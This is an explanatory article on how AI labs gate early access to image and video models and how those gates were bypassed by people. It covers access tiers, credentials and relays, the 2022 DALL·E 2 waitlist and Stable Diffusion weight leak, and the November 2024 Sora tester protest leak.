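# Gated early access to image and video models, and how the gates have been bypassed

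## How early access to a model is granted and controlled

Early access lets a limited group use a new AI model before its developer releases it to everyone. AI laboratories often offer it for models that generate images and video. The group may consist of artists the laboratory chose, people who signed up to a waitlist, holders of an invite code, or companies that applied for an account and got one. The gate that keeps everyone else out is a check by the laboratory's servers, which refuse any request that arrives without a valid credential (a password, key, token or code).

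Since 2022, people have bypassed such gates. Testers have opened their own access to the public, sellers have traded invite codes, and thieves have used paying customers' keys. In at least one case a copy of the model got out, and the developer could not cut off access to it. How much harm a failure can do, and how quickly the developer can end it, depends on what the developer handed over.

### From fully closed to fully open

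*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. An API (application programming interface) lets software, rather than a person at a web page, send requests to a model. The examples in the table are Solaiman's.

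| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use the system in steps, with time between them for research and monitoring | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type prompts into a page or app while the model stays on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
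| Downloadable | Run a copy of the weights on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The further down this table a system sits, the more outside researchers can learn about it and the less control the developer has over what people do with it. Early-access programmes span more than one level, because the second level describes a release schedule (OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019), while the others describe how much of the system outsiders can use. Solaiman treats who gets access, a selected group or the public, as a further choice. A typical programme for a video model combines a staged schedule, hosted or API access, and restrictions on who can join.

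Governance researchers call the hosted part of this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Revocation means cancelling a credential so that the service no longer accepts it, and it is the most important of these powers when unauthorised people get access.

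A current example is Google's Genie 4, a world model that generates a moving scene, with sound, that responds as the user travels through it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the model on 27 October 2026, and at first only a limited set of testers could use it. On 18 November, Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers and let AI Pro subscribers join a waitlist, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google's own announcement, *Genie 4 is now available*, confirms the Ultra rollout but limits it to "eligible" subscribers.

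The selected testers therefore had Genie 4 to themselves for 22 days. The same stage lasted nearly six months for Genie 3. Google DeepMind (2025) gave that model to a small cohort of academics and creators on 5 August 2025, and Google opened it to Ultra subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes multiple weeks, and sometimes months or years. Three weeks is at the very short end of that range, although Google had by then watched the public use Genie 3 for most of a year and presumably applied some of what it learned to Genie 4.

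### Why laboratories hold a model back

Developers tend to cite safety when they give a written reason for limiting early access. Google DeepMind linked the small cohort for Genie 3 to the model's open-ended, real-time character, which it said created new safety challenges. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that a developer that starts with a few users has more time to find faults, and that any fault it misses does less damage than it would if everybody had the model.

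Part of that work falls to red teamers, testers whom a laboratory asks to find harmful or unintended behaviour. How much they can find depends on their access to the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. It considers black-box access suitable for a minor update or a model of low systemic risk, and recommends grey-box access when capabilities jump. An artist who types prompts into a preview page has black-box access, so by this standard a preview for creators is a weak safety test of a new generation of model. Small groups also miss problems that crowds notice. Solaiman recalls that Meta released its Galactica language model with an open demo, then withdrew the demo within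 three days after members of the public pointed out its risks.

Testers also tell developers what to build. Google says that early users of Project Genie, the web application through which it offers these models, wanted more control over what happens in the generated worlds. Genie 4 lets users change the weather or add a character by typing while they explore. Bellan (2026), in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, described the January opening as part of a broader effort to collect user feedback and training data, so the company benefited from users' sessions as well as their subscriptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers also use staged deployment to gather data on how to configure their access controls.

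Scarce computing capacity is another plausible reason for restricting access, though it is less well documented. Particle News' *Google DeepMind rolls out Project Genie*, an aggregator's summary, attributes the original one-minute limit on Genie 3 sessions to heavy demand for computing. Video prices are consistent with this explanation. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* reports that the company charges $0.29 per second for Full HD video made from text, or $5.80 for a clip of the maximum 20 seconds. This price isn't the company's own cost, but it gives some idea of the computing resources a person uses when they get in with someone else's credential.

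The case for giving defenders early access comes from cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers decide who gets early access according to how much the recipients would help people who protect computer systems. The least strict version is an open beta for all security developers. A stricter one favours those who can build products for specific defensive needs, and the strictest admits only developers who serve the highest-priority sectors. This reasoning applies less easily to image and video models. Solaiman reports that detection tools perform worse as generators improve, and people who build detectors for generated video would benefit from early samples. But the laboratory could supply samples without giving those people access to the model.

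Laboratories also grant early access for publicity. When the Chinese company Kling released its 3.0 video model, it gave subscribers on its Ultra tier exclusive early access. A YouTube channel called Theoretically Media also had the model early and published a detailed first-impressions video. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* found no official details on a general release and relied on the channel for the expected date. Google's gallery for Project Genie also displays worlds that a filmmaker and a creative technologist made with early access. For publicity, a laboratory wants testers who have an audience and will show their results widely, whereas for a safety test it would want people who probe for faults and report them in private. Both groups may well end up in the same programme with the same kind of credential.

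Solaiman's main worry about gating is that it concentrates power, since the developer alone decides who may study or profit from the system, and a narrow group of testers makes it more likely that the system will work badly for people unlike them. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that if a competitor releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can use that one instead. How much a gate protects the public therefore depends partly on what other developers have released.

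### The four common gates

The laboratory picks its testers and checks who they are and what they do, usually once, before the programme begins. Engadget's *Google's generative AI video model is available in private preview* reported that OpenAI's video model Sora was still available only to select artists, academics and researchers in late 2024. Some of the artists had leaked it by then.

A waitlist involves a lighter check. Applicants fill in a form or press a button, and the laboratory chooses whom to admit. In 2025, Google Cloud's page for a preview of Veo 3, another video model, included a form for customers to request advanced features. How much a laboratory learns about an applicant varies widely. Only AI Pro subscribers can join the queue for Genie 4, so Google already has an account and a billing record for each of them. A laboratory that accepts any email address learns little more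 than that somebody controls the address.

A service that uses invite codes admits anyone who enters a genuine code that has not been used up. This suits a developer that wants an app to spread among friends at a controlled pace. However, the developer does not choose the new users, and the code is not tied to the friend it was meant for.

Approved customers usually face the closest examination. In July 2026, anyone could apply to use FLUX 3 Video, but its German developer, Black Forest Labs, had to approve their access, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*. The public had no API for the model at that point. The company has since dropped the approval requirement and now sells the model through its API and selected partners. Google used a related method for the first Veo in 2024, when it offered a private preview to customers of Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI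 development. A developer can also go further by keeping two versions of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes giving users who pass a review access to the full model through a separate, secured address, while everyone else gets a version without the dangerous capability.

These checks all happen before the person's first prompt. After that, the lab relies on the credential it issued, and this reliance causes most of the later problems.

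### What happens to one request

An approved tester can build a web page where anyone can describe a scene and receive a video. Such a page is usually called a hosted demo, and they are common on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The front end, the part of the service that a user sees, contains no model. It passes the visitor's prompt to a server that the tester controls. That server stores the tester's access token, a string that must accompany every request to the laboratory. A customer's API key is a similar, long-lived token.

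The server now writes a request to the laboratory's API and attaches the token. Cloudflare's *FLUX 3 Video*, a page for programmers who use that model through Cloudflare's cloud service, gives a sample request. It contains the model's name, the prompt, the resolution, the clip length and a sound setting, but no field describing the person who wrote the prompt.

When the request arrives, the laboratory's system checks that the token is genuine and has not been revoked, and that the account behind it may use this model and has some of its allowance left. Most services use "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Stronger kinds of token also require proof that the sender is the rightful holder. If the checks succeed, a filter may screen the prompt, the model generates the video, and a second filter may screen the result. The system records the transaction under the tester's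 account and sends the video to the tester's server, which passes it to the visitor's browser.

All the laboratory's controls in this sequence are around the weights, not inside them. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish a model from a system in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. They define the model as data, code and weights, and the system as the model plus the interface, usage records and infrastructure. They regard safety measures as a property of the system more than of the model.

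If a thousand people visit the tester's page, the laboratory still receives requests from one server with one valid token. It cannot count the visitors because the tester's server passes on no information about them. Solaiman makes the general point that a developer cannot fully monitor whether users share access, for example by lending credentials or sharing a screen. Usage records do provide indirect evidence. If an artist's account normally makes a dozen clips in an afternoon and suddenly submits hundreds of unrelated prompts around the clock, a laboratory that watches for such changes can notice within hours. The laboratory can also limit the damage in advance with a rate limit, which caps how much each account may generate in a given period, so the thousand visitors would have to share one tester's allowance.

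A relay, also called a reverse proxy, is a server that stands between users and a model's API and forwards their requests under its own credentials. It gives software the kind of access that the demo gives people through a web page. Many legitimate businesses depend on relays. A company with the developer's permission can use one to resell a model to its own customers, while an unauthorised relay may run on a tester's token or a stolen key. The traffic can look much the same in both cases, but the agreement behind the account is different. A developer that knows which accounts belong to its partners therefore has reason to be suspicious when another account starts to behave like a reseller.

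Once the laboratory has found the token, revoking it immediately cuts off every visitor to the demo. The tester also loses access, along with any colleagues who used the same token for legitimate work. If the people behind the demo have more tokens, they can switch to another, and the laboratory has to search again or suspend the whole programme.

### Outputs, access and weights

Three different things can get out, and the developer's position afterwards depends on which one does, but news reports tend to call any of these events a leak.

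A tester who posts an output (an image or video) against the rules cannot withdraw it, because anyone can copy it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe watermarks and metadata that can show where a file came from, which may help a platform label it or a laboratory trace it. A leaked output does not let viewers generate others, so the harm is limited to what it shows and what it reveals about an unannounced product.

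Leaked access lets strangers produce new outputs for as long as the credential works. The model remains on the laboratory's servers, so the filters still apply and the laboratory still collects records. Gipiškis and colleagues count it as an advantage of early hosted release that the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption if something goes wrong. Neither step undoes the outputs people have already made, so fair measures of how serious a leak was are the time between the first unauthorised request and revocation, the number of outputs, and what they depicted.

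If a model's weights leak, the developer can cancel every credential and the copies will still run, because they don't depend on its servers. Gipiškis and colleagues list the inability to decommission a model as a distinct risk. A user with a local copy can also weaken or remove its filters. The main remaining obstacle is hardware, since, as Solaiman points out, ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run large, powerful models. This obstacle is much lower for a compact image model than for the biggest video generators.

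Some early-access programmes offer model weights as well as hosted access. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a summary posted by a Hugging Face user, listed both API access and private weights as planned routes to FLUX 3 Image. Black Forest Labs can revoke an API customer's key, but a customer who receives the weights has a copy of the model itself. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that each additional recipient increases the risk of a weight leak, and that a larger group makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

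Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a gate on downloads is worth having. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes one for models that exceed defined safety thresholds but would still benefit science. Only credentialed researchers could download them, under security standards like those of the UK Biobank and other biomedical repositories. Solaiman calls such gates unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share things within their own circles, though she adds that they still create some barrier. A licence can forbid recipients to pass the weights on, but enforcing it takes time and money, and the developer first has to find out who broke it.

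## DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022: a waitlist and a research-only download

In 2022, OpenAI and the start-up Stability AI both restricted early access to similar image generators. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers and admitted users in batches, taking nearly six months to get from its first testers to open sign-up. Stability AI gave approved researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, so each of them had a copy of the model. It released the model to everyone 12 days later, though some copies may have reached the public sooner.

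### The DALL·E 2 waitlist

OpenAI widened access in five steps.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Scale or terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | Artists, researchers and other people OpenAI trusted | 200 people |
| 18 May | People from the waitlist, up to 1,000 a week | Over 3 million images so far |
| 20 July | People from the waitlist, in much larger batches | One million invitations over several weeks, with free and paid credits |
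| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day |
| 3 November | Developers, through an API | Over 3 million users and 4 million images a day |

The DALL·E 2 preview almost certainly began in April 2022, because OpenAI wrote in May that it had begun "last month". One version of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives the start date as March, but an archived copy of the same post (OpenAI, 2022) gives April.

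The biggest change came in July. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted about 9,000 people from the waitlist between 18 May and 20 July. Admitting a million at that rate would have taken 19 years. OpenAI therefore had only until the end of July to learn from a small group of users.

Faces were the main worry during the preview. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and to report problematic ones. This rule depended on their cooperation, since the model could still produce the images. By July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the service itself rejected uploaded images with realistic faces and refused attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI also used what it called "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces,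 and it had removed the most explicit material from the training data.

The July announcement also let users sell the images they made, including those from the preview. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four images.

OpenAI published one set of figures on misuse, in May. Its systems or users had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million images, this would mean fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 violations. This low rate is weak evidence of how the general public would behave, because OpenAI had chosen many of these users and the count leaves out violations that nobody flagged.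 OpenAI didn't update the figures in its July or September announcements, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate held after a million members of the public had joined.

The preview was probably more useful as a source of examples. Testers flagged biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and assess the fix described in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. After the fix, the system produced a more varied set of people when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI also adjusted its text filters and automatic detection of violations during these months.

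When the waitlist ended, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that OpenAI said it had opened access slowly because of safety concerns. The company said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent content, and that it had built new ways to detect and stop misuse. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) noted that the service was still in beta and kept its credit system, with the same prices and a capped number of free credits for new users.

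### The research-only download

Stability AI ran two early-access schemes for Stable Diffusion at once. According to Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion*, people could sign up for the beta or apply as a research entity. The beta was hosted, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that its more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Under the research scheme, people with permission could download the weights from Hugging Face.

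*Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (Kirn, 2022) reported the opening of Stable Diffusion to academic researchers on 10 August. The headline is a little misleading, because only the code was public at that point, and it was not much use without the weights. Stability AI had spent a month training those on a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips. A week later, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access.

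The developers said they limited the weights to academic research to prevent misuse and harm, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*. The original terms, preserved in the record of a later code change (Esser, 2022, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*), allowed research use only and forbade recipients to distribute the weights, directly or indirectly, without explicit consent. The gate therefore relied on about a thousand people following these terms. The model needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory and ran on consumer cards, so hardware did little to restrict its use.

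Several accounts say someone broke the promise. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reported that the model leaked before its public release and that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* also reports a leak, says users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, and dates the incident to 17 August. That entry is based on a single press article, and the date could refer to the deepfakes rather than the leak.

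Solaiman writes that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, but this does not settle the date either. Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, when Stability AI released the weights to everyone, so they could no longer leak. The count would match the Incident Database if the hosted beta had opened around 5 August. That is possible, because Stability AI already had thousands of beta testers when it gave the researchers access.

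The early circulation is therefore likely but unconfirmed. None of these accounts identifies who passed on the copy, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not mention a leak. The later leak of Meta's LLaMA language model makes the story more believable. Meta offered researchers the weights through a form and a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked quickly, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Two US senators then wrote to Meta's chief executive about the company's release strategy.

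If the date of 17 August is right, the public had Stable Diffusion five days early. An early copy would have been version 1.3, which researchers had and which had slightly less training than version 1.4, the one recommended in the public release. The change that Esser recorded also gave the sample image-generation program a checker for explicit results and an invisible watermark that marks images as machine-made. People with leaked weights and the older program would have had neither safeguard. But anyone could turn off the checker after the official release too, so a leak would have done little harm beyond what the planned release made possible a few days later.

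### Changing a service and recalling a copy

OpenAI applied its fix for biased images to the system around DALL·E 2, so users got it automatically and could not decline it. OpenAI could change its filters for everyone in the same way, and close the accounts of users who repeatedly tried to bypass them. These powers did not depend on the waitlist, so OpenAI kept them after it opened the service to the public.

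Stability AI had the same powers over DreamStudio, its own website for using Stable Diffusion, but not over downloaded copies of the model. It opened DreamStudio to the public on the day it released the weights. The company included a safety classifier in the package, but said in its announcement that users could readily adjust the settings. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) says that anyone who downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier.

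The licence of 22 August reserves the developers' right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if somebody breaks the rules. Under its terms, users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version and may not use the model for a list of purposes, such as defaming or harassing people. But the licence does not create a technical connection to the user's machine, and it gives users an irrevocable right under copyright to reproduce and distribute the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls such terms "effectively unenforceable" for a model with open weights.

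The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing the files from a public website as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. It also notes that developers who build on open weights inherit the model's flaws, and that nobody can make them adopt an update.

### Whether the rival made the waitlist pointless

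On the day OpenAI dropped the waitlist, a blog post called *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quoted a Hacker News commenter who thought DALL·E had "missed the boat": it had no equal when it launched, but within months people could use Midjourney or Stable Diffusion instead. The comment is mostly about OpenAI's market position, and on that point it has some force. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought the crucial difference was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing", which people could run at home and use commercially. Stable Diffusion was also cheap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* calculated that an image cost about $0.03 with DALL·E and £0.01 on Stability AI's website.

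OpenAI lost its head start, and probably some customers, because of the waitlist, but people kept joining DALL·E. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported twice as many users and images per day as the company had announced five weeks earlier.

Stable Diffusion did more damage to the goal of protecting people from harmful images. If OpenAI refused to make someone a fake picture of a politician, they could now make one with the new model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reports that pornography made with models derived from Stable Diffusion spread quickly, including images that resembled real people who had not consented. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to adapt such a model to a particular person with three to five photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that this extended the danger from celebrities to anyone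 with a few pictures online.

OpenAI's filters lost the most protective value here, but OpenAI kept them when it ended the waitlist, and they still did some good. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes the early Stable Diffusion models as not particularly accessible on their own, so a casual user whom DALL·E refused may well have given up. If OpenAI had removed its filters because a rival had none, over a million people could have committed the same abuse through a web page.

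OpenAI's waitlist served its purpose as a test despite the release of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI could not have learned from a rival's model which prompts got past its own filters, or how many violations its reviewers could handle. It had also learned most of what it would from a small group by then, since it began to invite a million people on 20 July, three weeks before the first researchers could download Stable Diffusion.

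Competition may have brought forward the end of the waitlist by some weeks, but there is no good evidence either way. The timing is suggestive, since OpenAI opened sign-up 37 days after the public release of Stable Diffusion. In its announcement, however, OpenAI mentioned only safety improvements and learning from users. Open sign-up was also a fairly small step, because OpenAI was already sending out a million invitations.

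OpenAI's document on the risks and limitations of DALL·E 2, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, warned that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it. A waitlist limits who can use a model but doesn't stop other developers from looking at the published results. Stability AI's launch announcement credits insights from DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, but it describes Stable Diffusion mainly as a continuation of its lead researchers' own earlier work, so the model might well have appeared without OpenAI's preview.

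Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, had a broader argument against holding models back. According to the Taipei Times (2022), he told critics that fake images would increase anyway and that people would learn to distrust what they saw. The prediction was reasonable, but his company was helping to make it come true. If every developer releases a model because some other developer will, none of them finds out how long a delay would have postponed the increase in fake images.

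### What became of the two gates

OpenAI never brought back the waitlist for DALL·E 2. In October 2023 it released a successor, DALL·E 3, to paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT, software that checks prompts, and blocklists among the safeguards. Customers needed only an account for access, and the remaining controls applied to each request.

Research-only access to Stable Diffusion ended on 22 August 2022, when the model was released to the public. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) quotes Mostaque as "delighted" with the release. Stability AI soon could not count on controlling even the official versions. Runway, whose researcher had co-led the original work, published version 1.5 itself. *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, shows that Hugging Face received a takedown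 request, marked the files as possibly subject to an intellectual property dispute, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 was out by the end of November. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, found its images noticeably better but described the company's choices as controversial. An update in July 2023 was meant to stop the model from producing some of the worst content. According to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, people who build applications with the model can easily remove those protections or use an older version.

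## The leak of Sora by its testers in November 2024

OpenAI showed the first clips from Sora, a model that generates video from text, on 15 February 2024, and released it to paying customers on 9 December. For most of the time in between, a few hundred artists could use it free of charge. On 26 November, some of them connected their access to a public web page to protest against the way OpenAI treated its testers. For about three hours, anyone could make videos with Sora. OpenAI then suspended access for everyone in the programme.

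The people behind the Sora leak published a letter explaining their reasons, and many of them signed it, whereas nobody has established who passed on the early copies of Stable Diffusion.

### The early-access programme

OpenAI recruited the artists after the February announcement. Its *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 users from over 60 countries sent the model more than 500,000 requests in nine months. That is an average of nearly 1,700 requests per person, or about six a day, although a few heavy users may account for much of the total. The protesters also put the number of testers at about 300.

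The original version of Sora took more than 10 minutes of processing to make a one-minute clip, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, and one filmmaker had to generate hundreds of clips before he got a usable one. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company was holding Sora back because it needed to perfect the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and increase computing capacity.

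The artists received no pay. They could use Sora for free and enter a competition whose winners would have their films screened. The artist Jake Elwes, one of the protest's two organisers, dismisses the scheme in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) as a call for "artworks" that would advertise the product.

OpenAI invited Elwes in October 2024, less than two months before the leak, and ran the programme at a fast pace on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Elwes told OpenAI early on that taking part would have to mean engaging critically with the system, and considered using lines from OpenAI's terms of use as prompts. Elwes also questioned why the company was making tools that could replace people who make images and videos.

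Accounts differ on how far OpenAI controlled what testers could publish. The protesters wrote that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before they could share it. Another artist from the programme says in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) that testers were free to publish what they made as long as they respected intellectual property rights. OpenAI told TechCrunch that artists had no obligations beyond using Sora "responsibly" and not sharing confidential details, but did not explain what either condition covered.

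These accounts may be compatible. Every clip came from an unreleased product, so OpenAI could have treated each one as confidential until it approved publication. The rules could also have changed during the nine months. Either way, the testers had agreed to some limits on what they said. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reports that a non-disclosure agreement restricted what one tester, the musician André Allen Anjos, could tell the press, even in OpenAI's defence.

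The artists' role was also somewhat unclear. The protesters said OpenAI had promised them roles as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". The system card describes the red teamers as a separate group from nine countries, who examined more than 15,000 videos between September and December 2024. Some people may have belonged to both groups, but making a film for a competition is very different from trying to get past the filters. An artist who expected to criticise the system and found that the main event was a showcase had some reason to feel misled.

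### Three hours on 26 November

The group put a demo on Hugging Face under the username PR-Puppets. It ran on a credential from the early-access programme, and visitors could type a short description to make clips of up to 10 seconds at up to 1080p. TechCrunch tried the demo and found a long queue, though several people posted results on X.

Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, citing the Washington Post, reports that around 20 artists leaked access to Sora. The published letter is signed by 17 names, at least one of which covers two people, and "other anonymous Sora testers". Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* gives the number of authors as 16, probably because the group was still adding names during the day.

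The figure of 20 probably refers to the artists who supported the protest. Elwes' website credits Elwes and an anonymous "hacktivist" with organising it, and a demo like this needs only one working credential. C21Media noted at the time that nobody knew how many of the 300 testers had taken part in the leak or supported it.

Reports also disagree about when the demo ended. TechCrunch found that it had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 26 November. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* dates the leak to late Tuesday and the shutdown to Wednesday morning. TechCrunch's date must be right, because Goldman (2024), *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, which Fortune published at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, already reported the shutdown. A Washington Post extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hits pause on video model Sora after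 artists leak access* also gives Tuesday. If the demo ran for three hours, as the protesters wrote, it opened at about 9 a.m. Eastern or slightly earlier.

OpenAI was slow to say whether the demo was genuine. Srinivasaragavan, in *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, cites a report by The Verge that the company would not confirm it. But OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this", which it would have had little reason to do if the demo were fake.

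Visitors made 217 videos before access ended, according to Elwes' website. The number was small partly because of the queue. It is close to the testers' usual output, since their half a million requests over nine months average about 230 every three hours. The comparison is rough because one request doesn't always produce one finished video, but it suggests that the leak about doubled the load on the model for one morning, which OpenAI could easily handle.

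### What the demo's code revealed

The demo's code was public, and several people read it. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the AI developer Tibor Blaho found that the demo sent its requests directly to OpenAI's Sora API with fixed authentication data from Hugging Face, so every visitor used the same stored credential.

This arrangement probably made the leak easier to stop. A user whose post appears in PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) suggested that people duplicate the demo, but added that his test had not worked. A duplicate would fail if the group had stored the credential separately from the public code, because it would include the web page but not the credential that OpenAI's servers required. If the group had published the credential, strangers could have built many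 such pages, although OpenAI could still have cancelled the one credential they all relied on.

Blaho also found signs that Sora existed in several versions and that the demo used one called "turbo". The code contained references to preset styles, including a "natural" one, and different modes of operation. Thirteen days later, OpenAI launched Sora Turbo, which it described as significantly faster than the model it had previewed in February.

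Some reports made the disclosure sound much larger than it was. Artnet wrote that the artists had leaked Sora's code, but the code on Hugging Face belonged to the protesters' own page. Drawing on Mashable, Nigam (2024) explains in *OpenAI Sora leak exposes tensions with artists* that the incident revealed nothing about how OpenAI had built Sora or what it had trained the model on. Many artists wanted to know about the training data because they suspected that OpenAI had used YouTube videos without permission.

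### What OpenAI still controlled

Goldman judged the leak much less serious than one that included the model's weights. The protesters never had the weights, so OpenAI's own machines generated all 217 videos. When OpenAI stopped accepting the credential, the demo could no longer generate videos, and only the letter remained on its web page.

Until then, OpenAI's other controls still applied. Most of the clips TechCrunch saw on X carried the company's visible watermark, so viewers could tell where they came from. The filters were presumably working too, since the requests went through the same API as any tester's. In tests OpenAI published at the December launch, its checks stopped 97.6% of about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, but it gave no figure for the version that ran on 26 November.

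The leak came before the red teamers had finished testing Sora. They had already found that some kinds of text prompt weakened the safeguards, that people could use the editing tools to turn a borderline clip into a forbidden one in several steps, and that the checks on uploaded images and videos had gaps. OpenAI was still fixing such problems in November, so the leak gave the public access to a system that the company did not yet consider ready.

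The protesters' page limited this risk, intentionally or not. According to press descriptions, the demo accepted only text prompts, so the public could not use the upload and editing tools. The most extreme result TheWrap mentions is a clip of a drug-fuelled techno club.

OpenAI could not take back the videos people had made with the tool. The Decoder noted that the videos had disappeared from Hugging Face along with the working demo. But a later copy of the page has a section for videos made while the tool was up, and people had already posted others on X.

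Quartz reported that OpenAI removed access for all artists, so around 280 people lost the use of Sora because of something that about 20 had done. OpenAI has not explained why it went so far. It may not have known which testers were involved, or whether they had other credentials that could restart the demo. Elwes describes the group as sharing indirect access to "the early access api key", and if many testers used the same key, OpenAI could not have cancelled it for only some of them. In any of these cases, suspending everyone was the quick and safe choice, though it punished the artists who had kept to the rules.

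### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

*Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues that accompanied the demo, complains about unpaid work, "art washing" and control over what testers could show.

The protesters objected that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and experimenting unpaid for a company worth $150 billion. Only a few would win the competition, and the protesters thought the reward tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI would gain. The Domus artist, who entered the competition, puts the prizes at around $1,500.

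They used "art washing" to mean that OpenAI was using artists' reputations to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. In their view, the approval requirement made this worse, because a company that decides which outputs the public sees can hide the failures. They concluded that the programme was more about advertising than about creative expression and criticism.

The testers did not object to AI art itself, and pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had. Several had worked with AI for years. They encouraged other artists to try open video models, such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, or to train their own, but acknowledged that many people lack the hardware or technical skill. They asked the makers of such tools to pay artists fairly.

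OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It said hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards, that it had been excited to offer them free access, and that it would continue to support them through grants, events and other programmes. The Domus artist confirms that testers did not have to report bugs or promote the company, and would have refused to join if either had been required.

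So the two sides were largely arguing about different questions, one about whether people may decline to do a job and the other about whether those who do it deserve payment. The protesters' best evidence that the work was valuable is OpenAI's own system card, published two weeks after the leak, which credits the artists with specific changes to the product. For example, after they explained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one, while keeping hidden data about the videos' origin in the file. OpenAI also learned that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT, and it used prompts from the early-access period in the tests that helped it set its filters.

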